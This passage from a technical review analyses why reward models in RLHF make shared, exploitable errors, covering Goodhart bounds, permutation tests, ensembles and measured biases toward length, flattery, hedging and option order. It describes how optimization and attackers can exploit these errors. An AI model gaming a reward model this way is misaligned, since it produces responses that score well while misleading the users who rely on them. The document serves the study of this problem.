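Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a more general version. Suppose the error is independent of the true reward. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward returns to its starting value as selection on the score becomes stricter. If the error has a light enough tail and the true reward has no upper bound, the average true reward grows without limit. They also showed that the KL penalty in RLHF may not help against heavy-tailed error. A language model can behave almost exactly like the starting model but very occasionally produce a response with an enormous score. If it raises the probability of responses scoring above s to c/s, its average score rises by roughly c, for any c, while its KL divergence from the starting model approaches zero as s increases.

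With finitely many inputs, errors can resemble a heavy-tailed distribution only up to some maximum, so whether they do has to be measured. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B gave to responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores for random token sequences were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring sequences found none extreme enough to exploit the KL penalty. These tests measured scores rather than errors, but light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors. But Gao and colleagues had found that strong optimization eventually lowers the gold reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on the true reward, which would violate the independence assumption.

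Dependence between the error and the goal can make selection harmful. In an example by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is lower. As selection gets stricter, the average goal among the selected inputs falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses an example in which the goal is never negative and averages 1, and errors tend to be large where the goal is low. For one choice of parameters, inputs that score above 20 have an average goal of about 1/400.

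They also give a formula for normal distributions. Let a be the variance of the true reward, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to be high together. Among inputs that score above a high threshold m, the expected true reward is roughly

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

When a = b, the factor is one half, as in best-of-100, whatever the covariance. When a = 1, b = 4 and c = 0, it is one fifth. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true reward varies more than the error, which keeps the factor positive. Without that assumption the factor can be negative, which means that higher scores go with worse responses. For example, it is −1/4 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5.

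In all of these models, each input's true reward and error can be drawn from one joint distribution, independently of the other inputs. The reward-error pairs are then permutation-invariant, and all ways of choosing which inputs to try are equally good, but keeping the highest-scoring input can still be a bad policy.

### Invariant for whom?

If the probabilities in these arguments describe retraining with new seeds and annotators, invariance means that no input is more prone to overrating than any other. A searcher could test this by training several reward models on similar data and comparing their errors. If these models all overrate the same inputs, the target model probably does too, and its errors are not invariant for someone who has seen the other models.

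If the probabilities describe a searcher's ignorance about one fixed reward model, invariance can hold for any reward model at all. Suppose someone gives each of N responses a random number from 1 to N, and the searcher sees only the numbers and the scores. Let e₀ be the actual error function and π(i) the response behind number i. The searcher faces the function

f(i) = e₀(π(i))

All N! ways of assigning the numbers are equally likely, and each distinct arrangement of the errors comes from the same number of assignments, even if some errors are equal. All arrangements are therefore equally likely, so the condition that Igel and Toussaint proved necessary and sufficient for a tie holds exactly, even if the reward model overrates every long response and no short one. The true rewards move with the scores, so this searcher is in the situation where whole pairs are shuffled.

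Invariance therefore depends on both the reward model and the information the searcher has. For a person or language model that reads the full text, the errors are invariant only if nothing in the text helps predict them.

### Means, variances and covariances

For errors across retrained models, invariance makes definite predictions. Alabert and colleagues derive them by comparing search methods that start in different places. One method may try input x first and another x′, so if all methods tie, e(x) and e(x′) must have the same distribution, and therefore the same mean and variance. One method may start with one pair of inputs and another with a different pair, so every pair must have the same covariance. If n inputs are listed in order, the covariance matrix of their errors must have the form

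aI + bJ

where I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and J consists entirely of ones. Each error has variance a + b and each pair has covariance b.

The constant b cancels in any comparison between groups. Under invariance, the average error of 1,000 long responses minus that of 1,000 short ones has mean zero and variance a/1,000 + a/1,000. With a = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.045 points. The same holds for any other two groups of 1,000, such as flattering and blunt responses, so no feature should be associated with an unusually large gap. Measured gaps between such groups can test this prediction.

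Alabert and colleagues also show that the common covariance can't be lower than −V/(n − 1), where V is the largest variance. Shuffling a fixed list of errors that sum to zero reaches this limit. The six errors in the Mars table have variance 2.91, so each pair has covariance −0.58 when the errors are shuffled. With a million inputs, the lower limit is practically zero.

A reward model's errors should be shuffled only within a prompt, after subtracting each prompt's average error, because training leaves the level of the scores for each prompt undetermined. Lamparth and colleagues note that the ideal model under KL-penalized training doesn't depend on this level. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt multiplies the responses' probabilities by the same factor, which rescaling them to sum to one removes. If the errors on one prompt are all ten points higher for this reason,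 moving some of them to another prompt would turn a harmless constant into serious errors.

If the distribution of errors stays the same however the responses to each prompt are separately shuffled, errors on different prompts must be uncorrelated. An error on one prompt must have the same covariance with every error on another prompt, and since the errors on the other prompt add up to zero, this covariance must be zero. A bias towards length would make errors on different prompts correlated if its strength varied between training runs, because a run with a strong bias would overrate long responses to both prompts.

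Even if errors are invariant within each prompt, they can differ between prompts. They might be small on greetings and large on medical questions, for example, and a searcher could then find large errors faster by choosing medical questions. Search strategies tie only in choosing among responses to the same prompt.

Errors can also pass all these checks on means, variances and covariances without being invariant. Suppose all errors are independent, short responses have errors of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and long responses have errors of +10 or −10 with probability 0.5% each and otherwise none. Every error has mean 0 and variance 1, but someone looking for an error of 10 would find one only among long responses.

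### Independence, zero mean and arbitrary corruption

Invariance is easy to confuse with other assumptions about errors, such as independence, but neither of these two implies the other. For instance, errors can be independent of each other without being invariant if they have a wider spread on long responses.

Nor does invariance require errors to average zero, as a constant error shows. Conversely, Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors average zero at every level of the true reward and have light tails, yet selection stops helping. The true reward is standard normal. The error has a standard deviation of 2 where the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero elsewhere. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these middling inputs, because an error of 5 is far more common than a true reward of 6. As the threshold rises, the average true reward approaches 1 instead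 of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but among the middling inputs, those near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score.)

A much more pessimistic assumption is that errors could take any form. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that moves between states and observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each. A corruption function determines the observed reward from the state and the true reward. The agent's regret is how much less total true reward it collects than the most it could have collected had it known the true rewards. The paper proves that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

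The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which every true reward t becomes 1 − t and the corruption function is changed so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves identically in both. If it collects a total true reward of G over T steps in the first world, it collects T − G in the mirror world. If M is the highest total that any policy could collect in the first world and m is the lowest, then the highest possible total in the mirror world is T − m. The agent's regret is therefore M − G in the first world and (T − m) − (T − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. The worst policy has a regret of M − m in the first world, and choosing the first world to make this as large as possible gives the theorem.

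Suppose a reward model scores two responses 0.9 and 0.2. The true rewards might match these scores, or they might be 0.1 and 0.8, with errors that reverse the order. If both are possible, no number of further scores can show which response is better. Wolpert and Macready's theorem concerns average performance in finding values, while this one concerns the worst case in learning what the values mean.

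Invariant errors that are independent of the true reward are far easier to deal with than arbitrary corruption, because they largely cancel in averages. If independent errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average error of 1,000 responses has a standard deviation of only 0.03 points, so the average scores of two such groups would show quite accurately which group is better. Under arbitrary corruption, the reward model could overrate every response in one group by the same amount, and then averaging doesn't help.

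An agent can perform badly even when few states have corrupt rewards. Everitt and colleagues constructed a class of environments with at most two corrupt states. In the worst of them, an agent that maximizes observed reward loses nearly as much as possible, and so does one that maximizes its best estimate of the true reward. If at most q states give false readings, and the agent can observe each state's reward from more than 2q different states, a majority vote always gives the true value. One reading from a state known to be safe is also enough.

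More data of the same kind may not help with this. Lamparth and colleagues note that no number of preference comparisons fully determines the reward, so a feature that merely accompanies good answers can look the same in the data as one that makes them good.

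## Why training produces errors that inputs share

A reward model scores a response by computing a few thousand numbers from its text and adding them up, using the same fixed weights for every response. An error in one weight therefore affects the scores of many responses.

### The score as a weighted sum

The layer that developers add to a language model to produce the score is usually linear, and it takes the place of the layer that predicts the next word. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the formula. After reading the prompt and response, the network produces a list of d numbers, its final hidden state h(x). These are its learned features. The new layer, called the reward head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It also adds a constant, which cancels in every comparison, so we can write

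r(x) = w·h(x) = w₁h₁(x) + … + w_d h_d(x)

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), d is 4,096 in the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 16,384 in the one with 405 billion.

The true reward can be written in terms of the same features. Let w* be the weights that fit it best by least squares, and let u(x) be the part of it that no weighting of these features can reproduce. Then t(x) = w*·h(x) + u(x), and subtracting this from the score gives

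e(x) = (w − w*)·h(x) − u(x)

Because of the first term, one wrong weight adds an error to the predicted reward of every input that has the feature, in proportion to how much of the feature the input has.

Suppose there are only two features, length in hundreds of words and agreement with the user on a scale from 0 to 1. The true weights are 0.2 and 0.5, but the reward model has learned 0.6 and 1.5. Subtracting the true weights from the learned ones gives the shared part of the error, 0.4 × length + 1.0 × agreement.

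| Response | Length | Agreement | u | True reward t | Score r | Shared error | Error e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, disagrees | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Long, disagrees | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Short, agrees | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Long, agrees | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Medium, partly agrees | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.45 | 1.95 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

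Best-of-5 would return the long response that agrees, although only one of the five has a lower true reward.

If u were zero everywhere, two measured errors would be enough to predict all the others. An error of 0.4 on the short response that disagrees would mean that the weight on length is 0.4 too high. An error of 1.4 on the short response that agrees would then mean that the weight on agreement is 1.0 too high. A 500-word response that agrees with the user would therefore have an error of 5 × 0.4 + 1.0, or 3.0.

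### Which families of errors survive every shuffle

The shared errors also satisfy equations that shuffling breaks. In the table, going from short to long adds 0.8 to the shared error whether or not the response agrees with the user (1.2 − 0.4 and 2.2 − 1.4). The two increases would be equal for any choice of weights. If we swap the shared errors of the first two responses, going from short to long subtracts 0.8 when the response disagrees and still adds 0.8 when it agrees. No choice of weights produces such errors.

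This argument generalizes to subspaces. A set of functions on N inputs is a subspace if adding two members, or multiplying a member by any number, always gives another member. Its dimension is the smallest number of members from which we can build all the others this way. Suppose shuffling the inputs never takes a function out of the subspace.

1. If every member is a constant function, the dimension is 0 (when the only member is zero) or 1.
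2. Otherwise, some member has different values at two inputs, i and j. Swapping these values gives another member. If we subtract it from the original and rescale, we get a function that is +1 at i, −1 at j and 0 everywhere else.
3. Shuffling can move the +1 and the −1 to any two inputs, so the subspace contains all functions of this kind. From them we can build every function whose values add up to zero. Grinberg (2025), in *An introduction to the symmetric group algebra*, shows that N − 1 of them are enough, namely those with the −1 at the last input. The zero-sum functions therefore have dimension N − 1.
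4. The only subspaces that contain all zero-sum functions are the zero-sum functions themselves and the set of all functions, which has dimension N.

So the dimension must be 0, 1, N − 1 or N. *Equivariance Everywhere All At Once* (2025) states the same fact as a decomposition into two irreducible parts, the constants and the zero-sum functions.

The same reasoning applies to the smallest subspace that is certain to contain a random error function. If the function's distribution is permutation-invariant, every shuffled version of this subspace is also certain to contain the function. Since the subspace is the smallest one that does, each shuffled version must be the same subspace, so it is one of the four that shuffling leaves unchanged. Errors that span d dimensions, with d between 2 and N − 2, therefore cannot be permutation-invariant. Errors that span one dimension can be permutation-invariant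 only if they are constant, which makes them harmless.

Suppose a prompt has N = 1,000,000 possible responses and the reward model has d = 4,096 features. If developers retrain only the reward head and u is zero, the errors from all possible runs span at most 4,096 dimensions. To be invariant under permutation, the errors would have to span at least 999,999 dimensions, unless each run produced the same error for every response.

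The argument takes the features as known. For a searcher who sees only shuffled labels, the errors are still invariant.

The share of the errors' variance that the features explain is a better measure of how far the errors are from invariance, which a dimension count can't show. If the million errors were invariant, the best-fitting weights on 4,096 features would explain d/(N − 1) of the variance on average, or about 0.41%. If u were zero, the weights would explain all of it. The two features in the table explain 59% of the variance in the five errors, but they would explain 50% on average if the errors were shuffled, so five responses are far too few to tell whether the errors are invariant.

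### Changing features and rough judgments

Training usually changes the features as well as the weights. *CRISP* (2026), for example, builds a reward model for culturally appropriate behavior by adding a random reward head to a Qwen3 model and training the whole network. Each such run has its own features h, and the errors from many runs could together span far more than 4,096 dimensions, so the dimension count doesn't rule out invariance across runs. The count still applies to someone who can read the features of the model under attack and is uncertain only about its weights.

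Another objection is that human judgment may change sharply between similar inputs. Changing "Mars has two moons" to "Mars has three moons" alters one word but makes the answer wrong. Suppose a reward model gives both sentences a score of 1, while their true rewards are 2 and −2. The errors are then −1 and +3. A smooth reward model can therefore have an error that changes sharply where human judgment does, and this variation is in u. In mathematics or code, where one character can decide whether an answer is right, u might be much larger than the shared error.

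The strength of this objection depends on what the probabilities describe. If they describe variation between retraining runs, human judgment is held fixed. As long as the features are also fixed, u is the same function in every run, so it adds only one dimension to the 4,096, however jagged it is. If one run overrates a response because of a jump in human judgment, the next run will tend to overrate it too.

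The objection is stronger if the probabilities describe a searcher's ignorance. Someone who doesn't know the true reward may have no idea where the jumps are, so u could be invariant for that person. The shared error would still guide this searcher, but only a little if it were small compared with u. However, anyone who knows how many moons Mars has can predict this particular jump.

The two-feature example is also too simple, because the coordinates of h aren't labeled with properties such as length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the hidden states of five reward models that correspond to such properties. They took the average hidden state of responses with the property, subtracted the average for matched responses without it, and removed the resulting direction from h. This reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty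 and the position of an answer, but biases related to flattery and to the writing styles of particular language models persisted. The score is exactly linear in h, but a named property need not be. When a property such as flattery isn't linear in h, a weight error can still affect many flattering responses, but correcting it takes more than subtracting one direction.

### What preference data leave open

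Some errors in the weights arise because the data don't determine the weights. If the errors were pure noise instead, more data would shrink them and each run would have different ones.

Suppose that in every training pair, the longer response has 200 more words and agrees with the user, while the shorter one disagrees. Ignoring u, their scores differ by 2w₁ + w₂, where w₁ is the weight on length per 100 words and w₂ is the weight on agreement. With the true weights, the difference is 2 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.9, so under the Bradley–Terry model 71% of judges prefer the longer response. Any other weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 0.9 give the same 71% and therefore the same loss, however many such pairs the developers collect.

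The starting point decides which of these weights training finds. The loss depends on the weights only through 2w₁ + w₂, so each step of gradient descent changes w₁ twice as much as w₂. Training that starts from (w₁, w₂) = (0, 0) ends at (0.36, 0.18), and training that starts from (0, 1) ends at (−0.04, 0.98). The last column of this table is a comparison that never occurs in the training data.

| | Weight on length | Weight on agreement | Predicted share preferring the longer response in training pairs | Predicted share preferring "long, disagrees" to "short, agrees" |
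|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.2 | 0.5 | 71% | 48% |
| Trained from (0, 0) | 0.36 | 0.18 | 71% | 63% |
| Trained from (0, 1) | −0.04 | 0.98 | 71% | 26% |

A new sample of annotators would change the 0.9 slightly, but it would not move the weights in a direction that the pairs don't constrain. Two runs from the same starting point would therefore make nearly the same mistake. In real data, length and agreement don't always go together, so more comparisons gradually separate them, though features that rarely vary on their own take the most data to separate.

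Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this ambiguity in idealized decision problems in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They point out that the ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. In the example, it is harmless while every long response agrees and every short one disagrees. But optimization can produce long responses that disagree or short ones that agree, and then the choice of weights matters.

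### Errors that come from pretraining

Two reward models trained to predict the same judgments have the same true reward, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other:

r₁(x) − r₂(x) = e₁(x) − e₂(x)

If the two models use the same zero point and scale, any difference between their scores is a difference between their errors. Researchers therefore don't need a gold reward to study how errors depend on training, although they will miss the errors that both models share.

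In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used such comparisons to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. For summarizing Reddit posts, the 25 largest models (3 billion parameters each) were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

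Their choices in best-of-64 were much less alike. Two of these models with different pretraining picked the same summary 26% of the time, and two with the same pretraining did so 43% of the time. Chance agreement would be 1.6%. For the smallest models the difference was larger, with 30% agreement for different pretraining and 59% for the same pretraining. All 25 models were trained on the same preference data and had about the same accuracy, so the extra agreement between models with the same pretraining is probably due to shared errors rather than shared correct choices.

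The scores of the winning summaries give a rough idea of how large these errors are. A random summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 scored 2.88 under the model used to select it, 2.63 under models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed, and 2.35 under models with different pretraining. So 0.25 of the apparent 2.21-point gain disappears when the fine-tuning seed changes, and another 0.28 disappears when the pretraining also changes. The remaining 1.68 points contain the real improvement and any errors that all the models share.

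In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score one-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama ranked words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", higher than models built on Gemma did. The Gemma models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". When the questions asked for the worst thing, the differences reversed. The differences were of medium size, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart.

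Nobody knows the correct answer to such a question, but two models meant to predict the same annotators can't both be right when they rank the same words differently. Here the disagreement varies with the meaning of the words, so the errors of at least one of the two families do too.

The ten models came from several developers, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. When they trained on 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. With a larger dataset, the gap closed after roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, but a reward model built on Qwen still differed from the Llama one at that point. Some models from other developers showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method deliberately preserved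 part of the original language model.

We would expect this if training corrects the weights that the comparisons bear on and leaves the others near where they started. The gap also exists before any reward training. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models that Christian and colleagues compared, Llama leaned towards "freedom" and Gemma towards "love", and the difference generally grew with model size. Using larger models may therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

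### What averaging removes

If errors differed at random between training runs, developers could remove most of them by averaging the scores of several reward models. Suppose half of the error variance is shared by all models and half is independent. Averaging five models reduces the independent half to a fifth of its size, so 60% of the original variance remains. Adding more models cannot bring this below 50%. For training, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the ensemble grows, the language model that maximizes the ensemble's average score under a KL penalty approaches the one that is optimal for the mean reward, including any bias in that mean.

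In the summarization experiment, Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the picks with summaries from the starting model. Summaries picked by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model won 85.3% of the comparisons. Averaging five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90.0%. The larger model had learned from the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model used as a judge also preferred the summaries picked by the ensembles.

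But some errors remained even when the five models had different pretraining. In reinforcement learning for helpful dialogue, about half of the responses were lists by the end of training, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected responses, so the annotators had shown no overall preference for lists that the models could have learned. On the summarization task, training with the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

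Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning moves responses far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal these errors, because a shared error cancels when we subtract one model's score from another's. Finding them requires human judgments, a gold reward that doesn't share them, or pairs of responses that differ in one feature but not in quality.

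## How errors follow length, flattery and style

Suppose a researcher measures a reward model's errors on a sample of responses and finds that the model tends to overrate the long ones. Some pattern like this would appear even if the errors were random, because any list of unequal errors correlates with some feature. For example, the feature "has an above-average error" correlates strongly with every reward model's errors but is useless for finding new ones. A fair test therefore requires the researcher to name the feature before looking at the errors.

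### Shuffling errors within prompts

If errors are invariant within each prompt, every assignment of a prompt's errors to its responses was equally likely. To run a permutation test, the researcher computes the correlation between the feature and the errors, then repeatedly shuffles the errors within each prompt and recomputes it. If hardly any shuffle gives a correlation as strong as the real one, either something very improbable happened or the errors are not invariant.

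The table shows invented errors for three prompts, each with two long and two short responses. Each prompt's errors add up to zero because its average error has been subtracted.

| | Errors of the two long responses | Errors of the two short responses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | +1.2, +0.5 | −0.4, −1.3 |
| Prompt 2 | +0.9, −0.2 | +0.3, −1.0 |
| Prompt 3 | +1.5, +0.1 | −0.6, −1.0 |

The long responses have an average error of +0.67 and the short ones −0.67, and the correlation between length and error is 0.77. Shuffling can put any two of a prompt's four errors on its long responses, which gives six equally likely outcomes per prompt and 216 across the three prompts. The correlation depends only on the sum of the errors on the long responses, which is 4.0 in the table. Only one other outcome has a sum at least that high, which is 4.5 and comes from exchanging −0.2 and +0.3 in prompt 2. Shuffling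 therefore gives a correlation of at least 0.77 with a probability of 2 in 216, or 0.9%. If the researcher did not predict beforehand whether long responses would have high or low errors, equally strong negative correlations also count, and the probability is 1.9%.

A researcher who looked at the errors first could pick the two most overrated responses to each prompt, search for something those responses share, and call that the feature. The test would then give a p-value of 1 in 216 for almost any set of errors, so the result would be worthless. Testing many features causes a milder form of the same problem. With 23 unrelated features and a 5% threshold for each, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 69%. To correct for this, the researcher can record the strongest of the 23 correlations in every shuffle and compare the strongest correlation in the real data with those values.

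With thousands of responses, a computer tries a random selection of shuffles. The shuffled correlations average zero, and for N responses to P prompts their standard deviation is roughly 1/√(N − P). For 10,000 responses to 1,000 prompts this is 0.011, so even a correlation of 0.05 would be strong evidence against invariance. But it would predict any single error poorly, because it accounts for only 0.25% of the variance.

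Researchers can guard better against hindsight by choosing a feature on one set of prompts, using any method, and then testing its predictions on new prompts. Agreement between separately trained reward models is also strong evidence.

All of this requires knowing the reward model's errors, which means having some measure of the true reward. The model's scores are far easier to collect, and the best-known early result on length is only about scores.

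### Longer answers, higher scores

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of comparisons: human judgments of answers to general questions, technical answers with their upvotes, and machine-generated dialogue. The models' scores correlated with response length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. Reinforcement learning then increased the average length of answers to general questions from 100 to 230 tokens.

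To measure how much of the gain in score came from length, the researchers sorted responses into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. On the general questions, scores for responses of similar length rose by 0.02 points, or 2% of the total gain of 0.82. Gains within bands made up 27% of the total for dialogue and 53% for technical answers, which were already close to the length limit before training.

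These figures describe scores, not errors. If longer answers really are better, an accurate reward model should score them higher, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may be more informative. Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to tell whether longer answers are better. They trained language models with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length, in place of a reward model. Simulated annotators preferred the results to the starting model's responses 56% of the time on general questions, 59% on technical ones and 64% in dialogue, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% when the real reward models were used.

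Either some lengthening improves the answers, or the simulated annotators, which were themselves language models, overrate length. Singhal and colleagues warn of the second possibility, but a simple preference for length can't be the whole explanation. On general questions, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from length-only training averaged 118 tokens and won 56%.

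Length helped predict the annotators' choices. Singhal and colleagues balanced the training comparisons so that the preferred response was shorter as often as it was longer. On the general questions, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is barely better than guessing.

A reward model can give length the wrong weight even when length affects the true reward. In the earlier two-feature example, the true reward rises by 0.2 points per 100 words. A reward model with a weight of 0.6 overrates long responses, and one with a weight of 0.1 underrates them, but both give longer responses higher scores. The correlation between length and score therefore doesn't show even the sign of the error.

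Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it makes no difference to the expected true reward among responses that share the same prompt and other features. By this definition, a feature can be spurious in one collection of responses and relevant in another. Length is often not spurious, because longer responses tend to differ in ways that people care about.

### Flattery and the annotators' own mistakes

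Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied which features of a response predict human preferences. They use "sycophancy" to mean seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict the annotators' choices from these features. The model predicted the preferred response in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. A single feature changed the probability that annotators preferred a response by up to about 6 percentage points, and agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features.

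This analysis measures only what annotators chose, not scores or errors. If annotators like to hear their own views repeated, a reward model that scores agreement highly predicts their choices correctly. It makes an error only if the true reward is a more careful judgment, such as one made after checking the facts. By that standard, the annotators make errors too. Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake to one that corrected it. They also found that best-of-n sampling with the reward model for Claude 2 gave less truthful answers than the same method did when the reward model's prompt included a request for truthful responses. These two comparisons provide evidence about errors because they involve known facts.

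Later work suggests that human preferences play a smaller and less uniform role. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared preferred and rejected responses in three datasets and found the preferred ones somewhat more validating on average, with many ties. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. So a higher score for agreement, like a higher score for length, can reflect real quality.

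A chatbot's flattery is also weak evidence of bias in reward models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked several language models through their stages of training and concluded that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training plays a secondary role. Those models learned from preferences without a separate reward model, so the result doesn't show that reward models are free of this bias. Researchers have to test reward models directly to find out.

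### Five reward models and questions with known answers

Fein and colleagues ran such tests on five reward models. Most of the tests use questions with known answers, so they measure error. The oldest model, which OpenAssistant released in 2023, is based on a small language model called DeBERTa. The other four are near the top of a public ranking. Three are from Skywork, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and one is from the research institute AllenAI.

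For the length test, they had a language model solve grade-school mathematics problems 100 times each, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, about 170 to 185 words long on average. The same language model then expanded each correct solution, to an average of 477 words. The reward model had to score the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the concise version of the correct solution and then with the verbose one. If its errors were invariant within each problem and the two correct versions were equally good, it would succeed equally often with both.

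| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Verbose correct answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agrees with a user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
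| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, and it did well only when the correct one was much longer. The four newer models did worse with the verbose version, by 7.5 to 25 points. A wrong answer to an arithmetic problem shouldn't beat a correct one because it is shorter, though verbose solutions may deserve slightly lower scores because a reader might find the padding annoying. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the newer models' developers, who overcorrected when they selected training data to remove the old preference for length.

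Length still affects the errors, but the sign of the effect has changed. The effect of verbosity averages only −4.8 points over the five models, but within any one model the errors of long responses tend to shift in the same direction, which varies by model. Across models, the errors of two long responses are therefore more strongly correlated than those of a long and a short one, which invariance rules out. An attacker who doesn't know the direction for a given model could find it by scoring a few problems with known answers.

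Scores alone would not have shown the reversal, because they rise with length for all five models over the responses in RewardBench 2, a general benchmark. The rank correlation is 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the four that penalize verbosity. These figures pool responses to different prompts. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.10 in absolute value. Much of the pooled correlation probably comes from differences between prompts, which is another reason to shuffle errors only within each prompt.

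The hedging test put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before answers to multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was stated directly, and this time all five models erred in the same direction. On the mathematics questions, Skywork's Llama model scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Most of the models also scored a wrong answer lower when it was hedged than when it was stated confidently, although hedging is better when the answer is wrong.

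Fein and colleagues tested for flattery by adding a sentence to the user's message that suggested an answer. They kept only questions on which the reward model had put the correct answer first without a suggestion, so a change in ranking could not reflect reasonable doubt about the answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the models put the suggested answer first in 24% to 63% of cases. The rate also varied by subject. For the AllenAI model, it was 76% on grade-school mathematics and 27% on a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers.

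A model that already ranks the correct answer first should always keep it first when the user suggests it. The AllenAI model did so in 99.6% of cases, but the DeBERTa model did so in only 60%. Some of the DeBERTa model's errors must therefore come from the added sentence disturbing its scores, not from a tendency to agree with the user.

The order of the options also affected accuracy, although it has no bearing on which one is correct. Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer through positions A to D and recorded accuracy at each. The standard deviation across positions was between 15 and 28 points for the DeBERTa model, depending on the benchmark, and from under 1 point to 17 for the others. When the question listed the options in a sentence, the DeBERTa model was more accurate if the correct one came last, while the newer models were generally more accurate if it came first, so option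 order is a second feature whose effect has persisted but changed direction.

The fifth bias concerns writing style, and the evidence for it is about scores only. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how much 4,800 responses resembled that model's writing by calculating how much more probable each response was under that model than under a panel of others. The correlations between these measures and the reward models' scores averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Chance is unlikely to explain them, since shuffling 4,800 scores gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.014. But some language models may write better answers, in which case an accurate reward model would also show such correlations.

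### Checking against human judges

These tests only work for questions with known answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used human judgments to cover open questions. They chose five features in advance (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness) and had a language model rewrite responses to increase one feature at a time. Because rewriting can also polish a text in other ways, they had the model rewrite the result again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Comparing reward models' choices with human choices on the same pairs measures the models' error.

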